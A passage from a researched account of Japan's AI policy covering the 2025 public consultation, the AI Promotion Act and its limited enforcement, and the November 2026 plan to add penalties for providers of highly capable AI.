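The government asked for comments on the draft interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. The secretariat counted 4,557 comments in its summary of the results.

| | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Number taking part | 1,868 | 38 |
| Comments | 4,217 | 340 |
| Part of the draft with most comments | Use of laws and soft law (about 23%) | Transparency and proper conduct (about 13%) |

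Many individuals said that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and asked for rules with penalties. They wrote most about copyright, deepfakes and false information. Some called for developers to disclose their training data or for compulsory watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content). One proposed starting with strict rules and relaxing them as AI improved, the approach Preferred Networks had rejected. Others objected that the group had not heard from the people whose work developers use as training data.

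Organisations mostly asked for restraint. They wanted reasonable limits on inquiries and certification, clearer definitions, and rules that matched those of other countries. But the newspaper publishers' association wanted a duty to disclose training data, and the recording industry wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content. On these points the rights holders were closer to the individuals than to the technology companies.

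The secretariat replied to most comments only that it had noted the opinion, often adding that the comment might inform future policy. It did not add penalties in response to the calls for them, but it made two changes to the text. The first set out what new government guidance might ask of developers: reducing harmful output, sharing information about risks, and supporting suitable transparency about training data. The second added examples of crimes that existing law had already covered, including a case in which someone put celebrities' faces on performers in sexual videos. The secretariat also pointed to a passage in the draft about considering whether to regulate AI that seriously threatened people's basic rights.

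Other comments led to smaller corrections. The group and the council noted that some countries required labels on AI-generated content, and they added labour laws to the table of risks. The draft had left out labour laws even though the table's example of bias was hiring and dismissal.

Comments could do little to change the basic plan. On the day he received the draft, Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill in line with it. By 20 January, three days before the consultation closed, Cabinet Office staff were already revising the wording of individual articles. The two bodies received the results at a 30-minute meeting.

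The comments do not show what the Japanese public thought about penalties. Participation was voluntary, and people with strong feelings or something at stake, such as artists who feared for their income, were more likely to comment. The number of individuals who took part, 1,868, does not remove this bias, even though it exceeds the roughly 1,000 people KPMG surveyed in Japan. Individuals also made more than two comments each on average, so the number of comments overstates the number of people. The secretariat counted comments by section of the draft, not by opinion, so even the share of participants who wanted penalties is unknown. The same caution applies to the 38 organisations, about a quarter of which were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries.

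One individual wrote that Japanese people are less inclined to sue than Americans, and that victims may let a violation pass because they cannot afford a lawsuit. The secretariat noted the opinion. The problem is serious for a policy built on existing law, because for several risks, including false statements by AI, the group and the council relied partly or wholly on the Civil Code, under which the victim usually has to bring a claim.

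## What did the group agree on, and what became of it in law?

The study group and the AI Strategy Council agreed on a law that would organise the government's work on AI and let it ask companies for help, with no penalty for those that refused. No member objected when Matsuo put the draft to both bodies on 26 December 2024, or the final version on 4 February 2025. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. By November 2026 the government was drafting penalties, partly because some companies had not cooperated with its inquiries.

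### The terms

In their interim report, the group and the council left most risk management to companies and reserved legal regulation for problems companies were unlikely to solve voluntarily. They said any such rule should protect a right or interest that needed protection and state clearly what it prohibited. Rules for business in general should also be manageable for companies of any size.

The group still wanted a statute, mainly to give the government the means to act. A central body would coordinate the ministries, have a legal power to ask them for help, and write a national plan for AI. The government would issue guidelines consistent with the Hiroshima AI Process. Officials would study how companies developed and used AI, with a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information. If AI caused serious harm, or seemed likely to, officials would look for the cause,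 advise the companies involved and inform the public.

Medical devices, automated vehicles and infrastructure would stay under their existing laws, unless new risks arose that those laws could not handle. The report left it to the ministries concerned to consider what more Japan needed to do about the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The agreement omitted the stronger proposals the group had heard. Developers would not have to tell the government about powerful models, report regularly on their risks or accept outside audits. Companies that run computing infrastructure would not need the licence that Microsoft's subsidiary had proposed. Certification stayed voluntary, and the agreement contained no penalties.

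### Why nobody objected

At the half-hour joint meeting in December, only five members spoke before Matsuo asked for approval of the draft, although the study group had discussed it separately earlier that day. According to the minutes, a member who spoke for business wanted Japan to rely on existing laws and guidelines, identify the risks in each industry that these did not cover, and only then debate binding rules. The member wanted the state to set goals and industry to work out the details. The member thought the draft reflected this approach and praised its consideration for companies. In February a member again offered the business community's support.

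Another member called the plan the best policy for the time being, arguing that it would give the world an alternative to the EU's comprehensive regulation and help attract AI companies to Japan.

Those who worried about consumers and job applicants got less of what they wanted. One member warned in December that targeted advertising could track people's thoughts without their knowledge and steer what they bought. In February a member was still asking for stronger consumer rights against discrimination, invasions of privacy and fraud. In its final report, the study group asked the government to look into both concerns but created no new rights for consumers or job applicants. The report did provide the central body that the member most concerned about hiring wanted.

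Some support depended on how the government ran the system. According to the February minutes, one member wanted the central body to have expert staff, a proper budget and the authority to gather information quickly. This member also wanted independent audits of the body's decisions where trade secrets or national security prevented openness.

At the end of the December meeting, Matsuo said the plan went beyond a "simple dualism" of hard and soft law and might be the most advanced system in the world. He argued that it used soft law where needed, while a stronger central body could respond quickly, the government would have some power to investigate, and companies would supply information.

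He was right that a law can do more than impose duties on companies. It can require ministers to make a plan and give officials a clear mandate to study incidents. But there is still a choice about whether the government can compel a company that refuses to supply information, and under the plan it could not.

### From report to statute

The Cabinet Office had to justify a new law to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. In its January 2025 briefing, the Office explained that Japan's basic law on science and innovation covered only research, while the basic law on digital society covered only the use of information. Neither dealt with national security. AI moved from the laboratory to the market so quickly that the government needed one policy for the whole process. Officials modelled the bill on a 2014 law on healthcare strategy, which also covers the process from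 research to practical use. Such laws mostly set out principles and plans, so a bill modelled on one was unlikely to impose detailed duties on companies.

Officials justified the safety provisions partly as a way to increase AI use. They cited a 2024 poll in which about 80 per cent of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. They concluded that Japan had to relieve these fears before more people would use AI. The poll is weak evidence for this conclusion, since people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to try it.

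Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and the government promulgated it on 4 June, according to a Cabinet Office summary. The chapters on the national plan and the central body took effect on 1 September. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), follows the interim report closely in some places and loosely in others.

| What the report recommended | What the Act contains |
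|---|---|
| A central body with power to ask ministries for help | An AI Strategic Headquarters of all Cabinet ministers, chaired by the prime minister, which can request documents and explanations from public bodies (Articles 19–28) |
| A national plan | An AI Basic Plan, which needs Cabinet approval (Article 18) |
| Guidelines that follow the Hiroshima AI Process | Guidelines in line with "international norms" (Article 13) |
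| Inquiries into AI and serious incidents, followed by advice | A duty on the state to collect information, analyse violations of people's rights and give guidance (Article 16) |
| A legal basis for asking companies to cooperate | A duty on businesses to cooperate with government measures (Article 7) |
| Existing laws for medical devices, vehicles and infrastructure | No new provision |
| Voluntary safety evaluation and certification | No certification scheme |

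The Cabinet Office's briefing gives the Hiroshima process as an example of the norms Article 13 refers to, though the article does not name it. Article 12, on shared facilities, can also support safety evaluation, because officials counted test methods among the resources the state should develop and share.

The duty to cooperate is stricter in wording than in effect. Businesses "must" cooperate, while research institutes and citizens need only "endeavor" to. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) nevertheless describes businesses' responsibilities under Article 7 as non-binding. That is accurate in practice, because the Act contains no penalties and gives officials no power to enter a company's premises or order it to answer.

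The Act also does not mention foreign companies, although the report suggested covering them explicitly. Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, which is broad enough to include them.

The report recommended inquiries when serious harm was likely as well as when it had occurred, but Article 16 mentions only cases in which someone's rights "are infringed". The article also allows "other research and studies" that help to promote AI, and officials who want to ask about a near miss have to rely on that general phrase. The Cabinet Office's explanation of Article 7 also emphasizes promotion. It justifies the duty to cooperate by the role businesses play in bringing research into everyday use, and does not mention accidents.

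The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as "innovation-first". The think tank traces this to a Japanese policy of "agile governance", based on the view that rigid rules made in advance will soon be out of date and may hold back innovation. The Act is easy to adapt because the government can rewrite the guidelines without going back to parliament. A supplementary clause also requires the government to review the Act itself in light of international trends and social change, and to act if necessary.

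### The Act in use

The government set up the new bodies quickly. An expert panel under the Act first met on 19 September 2025, again with Matsuo as chair. Thirteen of the 16 members listed as present in the minutes had sat on the study group or the council. The other three came from companies: Sakana AI, ABEJA and the advertising group Hakuhodo DY. Nobody from a consumer organisation attended.

The government consulted less carefully on the plan and the guidelines than on the study group's report, which had been open for comment for four weeks. In June 2026 it allowed less than a week for comments on a draft of the AI Basic Plan. The Japan Association of New Economy complained that this was too short for a plan with such wide effects, and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the consultation on the Article 13 guidelines. The system depends on companies' goodwill,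 so the government needs their advice.

The resulting policy mostly promotes AI. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 prioritize AI for particular industries and "physical AI", which acts in the real world through machines such as robots. They also tell ministries to review their own work as part of an "AI transformation" of society.

The government continued to use soft law on copyright. On 18 August 2026 an expert panel approved draft principles on transparency for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles apply to Japanese and foreign companies but have no legal force and carry no penalties. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, said this gutted regulation and abandoned the protection of rights. The paper is a committed opponent of the government, but its complaint matches calls in the 2025 consultation for compulsory disclosure of training data.

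The inquiries were the best test of the compromise because they depended most directly on companies' cooperation. A government working group wrote in November 2026 that officials had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. The working group did not name the companies or describe the inquiries, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a small news site's report on the Cabinet Office's papers. It is unclear how common the refusals were or how serious the matters involved were. Even so, they show that a statutory duty without a penalty did not secure every company's cooperation, though the group and the council had hoped it might.

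### The return of penalties

The government began to revise the Act about a year after it took full effect. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had opened the study group's first meeting as a minister, told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act and related systems.

The working group had started on 28 October. Its chair was Shishido, the law professor who had warned the study group in 2024 that a general AI law would regulate too much or too little. Three of the other six members, Tonomura, Ikegai and Atsushi Okada, had helped write the LDP volunteers' 2024 proposal for binding rules. The other three were ABEJA's chief executive, a computer scientist, and Miho Naganuma, who had represented Keidanren on the study group.

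An earlier report by 日本時事新聞 summarises the first meeting's minutes, which do not name the speakers. One member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others, and that the time might have come to require some disclosure by law. Another asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only feared, since the article assumed that harm had already occurred. Members also noted that sector laws did not cover the development and testing of models. Others did not want the Act to deal with every risk, and feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them.

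The working group then heard from six companies, whose positions varied more than those of most witnesses in 2024. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said voluntary action by developers was not enough. It supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, but wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report. Google asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before a model's release and to limit any incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model company, mainly wanted foreign services to face the same rules as Japanese ones.

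The outline that followed on 18 November covers only AI capable enough to play a central part in cyberattacks, in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or in serious disruption caused by AI behaving unexpectedly. It includes foreign services if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. Specialised low-risk systems may be exempt, and the working group was reluctant to place the same duties on companies that only build another company's AI into their services. Everything else would stay under existing laws and guidelines.

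| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Guidelines | A duty on providers of highly capable AI |
| Reports of serious harm | None required | Required |
| Answers to officials' questions | A duty to cooperate, without a penalty | A duty to report, with a penalty |
| Correcting a problem | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then orders backed by a penalty |
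| AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned | A larger role |

If an attacker uses a company's model to break into a hospital's computers, the 2025 Act lets officials ask the company what happened and advise it to strengthen its safeguards, but the company can refuse to answer. Under the outline, a provider covered by the rules would have to report the attack if the harm was serious enough. Officials could demand more information, recommend changes and finally order them. The company would face a penalty for refusing to report or disobeying an order, but not for having had weak safeguards. The working group calls this an "indirect" penalty.

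This design largely answers the group's and the council's objection that penalties require slow, precise drafting, because an order specifies what the company must do. The drafters still have to decide which models are covered. At the first meeting, a member expected the computing power needed for a capable model to fall and wanted models to be tested for ability as well. The outline gives no figure for computing power or ability.

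Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the government's AI strategy panel set out a draft bill along these lines on 27 November. The agency linked the change to a rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks and said providers of advanced services would have to take measures to prevent them. The government aims to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. Until parliament passes it, the 2025 Act remains in force without penalties.

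*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports a proposed maximum fine of ¥100 million, or about $628,000. Individuals could face up to a year in prison, and officials could inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. The fine is far below the EU's maximum for makers of general-purpose models, and California and other American states have set maximum penalties of up to $1 million. Japan's fine would be trivial for a large developer, the weakness SoftBank had warned of. Inspections and prison terms may worry executives more, but they will have little effect on a company with no staff or premises in Japan.

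Politicians still describe the policy much as Matsuo did. In May 2026, in its AI white paper *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the LDP called for a shift from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust". Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group in October that it was no longer adequate to debate whether to tighten or loosen rules. The working group saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI and kept the 2025 preference for voluntary action in most fields, but it chose binding law for the most capable models.

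The revision would not help the rejected job applicant or the artist whose work a developer used without permission. Both would still depend on existing laws and voluntary guidelines, because the working group thought it inappropriate to deal with all the risks of AI in one law.
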